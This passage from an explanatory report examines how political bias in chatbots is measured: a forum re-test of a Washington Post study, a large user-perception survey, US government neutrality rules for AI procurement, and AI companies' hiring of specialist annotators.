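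*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test on two of the models. The Post had told them to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without giving "the essay" a title. The author removed these conditions step by step, and in the last step also dropped questions about fringe positions, such as whether the US should conquer territory for resources. The author kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The table shows how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments.

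| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's own result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 15.8% | 0% |

A chatbot can mention both sides and still favour one, so the author had two AI models score the last set of answers more strictly. Under the stricter rule, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's showed at least some preference for the left. Under the looser rule, 16% of the same GPT-5.5 answers looked biased. Both results could be correct, since the looser rule counts answers that leave out the right's arguments and the stricter one counts answers that include them but give them less weight.

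The people who design a political-bias test make many such decisions, and their politics could affect any of them. A conservative might object that chatbots really are unfair on some of the questions removed as fringe. The 30% rule helps because critics can check it against opinion polls. It would help more if designers from both sides agreed on the rules before seeing any answers.

### What ordinary users think

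Another way to measure slant is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant*, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans to compare answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. The participants saw two answers at a time, without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 assessments.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, participants saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats perceived one in models from seven, although Republicans thought the slant was stronger.

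The Democrats' ratings are the more persuasive evidence. If partisan bias alone had produced the ratings, Democrats should have seen the answers as neutral or right-leaning. But participants may have judged the answers against what they think most Americans believe, and a true statement can differ greatly from that. Westwood and his colleagues doubt that this explains their results, because most of their topics involved conflicts between values that facts can't resolve. For example, participants saw an answer from an Alibaba model as left-leaning when it called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

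For the same reason, the study doesn't measure accuracy on contested empirical claims. Hall acknowledges that answers users consider neutral may not be factually correct, and the three researchers plan to test questions on which the facts are clear. Until then, a company that trained its chatbot to satisfy users of both parties would risk making it vaguer about established facts.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that telling the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant, especially among Republicans, and that users were more satisfied. The neutral answers used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. Such wording is sensible in an answer about the death penalty but would be misleading in one about whether the climate is warming.

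The next table compares the users' verdicts with the two later tests. The companies had released new models in the meantime, so the columns do not describe the same systems.

| Company | Users, 2025 | Anthropic's test, 2025 | The Washington Post's test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Most left-leaning | 89% even-handed | Most left-leaning |
| xAI | Second most left-leaning | 96% even-handed | Left more often than not |
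| Google | Least slanted | 97% even-handed | Both sides in 93% of answers |

Google does well and OpenAI poorly in all three columns, so their results probably don't depend only on who did the judging. xAI's results are less consistent. Newer models may be part of the reason, but the tests also measure different things. A chatbot could write equally good essays for both parties, as Anthropic's test requires, and still lean left when a user asks it directly what the government should do.

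OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with the public's. Its researchers called their models near-objective on ordinary prompts, while users had rated its models the most slanted of any company's, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's. The users had judged models earlier than GPT-5, which may explain some of the difference. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) noted that the public probably perceives more bias than OpenAI's researchers found. An AI grader following OpenAI's instructions can detect only the kinds of bias OpenAI's staff thought of, so a company should investigate a disagreement this large before trusting either result.

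### What the US government requires

Since December 2025, language models have had to be politically neutral to be sold to US government agencies. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) set out how agencies should apply an executive order that President Trump signed in July. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the models' answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

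Agencies judge compliance mainly from documents. They must ask each vendor for its acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way for users to report answers that break the rules. An agency that wants more assurance can request information about red-teaming, along with the methods and results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

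Vought sets no pass mark and does not tell agencies to ask about the politics or qualifications of the people who rated or tested the model. A vendor could apparently submit a test that its own staff wrote and its own model graded. The focus on intention also leaves out political leans that no one intended, which a model can pick up from its training text or from a one-sided pool of raters.

User reports are like red-teaming in that one person can bring a fault to the agency's attention. But if most of the staff who use a chatbot have the same politics, they will mainly report the faults that people like them notice. Someone at the agency or the vendor then has to decide which reports are justified, and that person's politics matter too.

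In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter putting these principles into its purchasing rules. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, went further in a draft contract clause in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that an earlier draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts to ensure" that a model follows the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. The June draft would also let the government run unannounced automated tests using its own questions, which it would have to reveal only if it used the results against the contractor.

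Keeping the test questions secret prevents companies from training a model to pass, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions cover both sides' complaints, at least until a contractor is in trouble. If officials from one party write all the questions, the tests will have the same blind spots as a red team from one party.

Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft, including the neutrality principles. GSA issued the clause in early October, before completing the formal rulemaking process. According to Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, it took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry groups had requested.

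### The move towards specialist annotators

Some companies have begun to prefer specialists for human feedback. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 data annotators, roughly a third of the team that helped train its chatbot Grok. The company told staff it was cutting back on generalists and prioritizing specialists. It said publicly that it would increase its specialist team tenfold and was hiring in areas such as science, finance, medicine and safety.

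These qualifications make sense for checking a proof or a diagnosis, but they have little to do with most contested empirical claims. Economists, criminologists or political scientists would have more relevant expertise, though they might well share a political lean. In its announcement, xAI described the subjects it wanted specialists to know but not the political mix it wanted.

A company can also influence what its annotators find by telling them what to look for. Business Insider reported in February 2025 that xAI's training material warned annotators about "woke ideology". Such a warning could help a left-leaning team notice faults it would otherwise miss. But it would make a right-leaning team even more one-sided unless the material also warned about bias in the other direction.

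Anthropic publishes less about whom it recruits. In the September 2026 system card, Anthropic says it uses data-work platforms to find people to compare answers, evaluate safety and do adversarial testing. It describes its standards for pay and working conditions, but not the workers' qualifications or politics. A company could publish the political make-up of its raters and testers as group totals without identifying anyone, much as the user study reported Democrats' and Republicans' ratings separately. Readers could then see which side's complaints a test was likely to miss.
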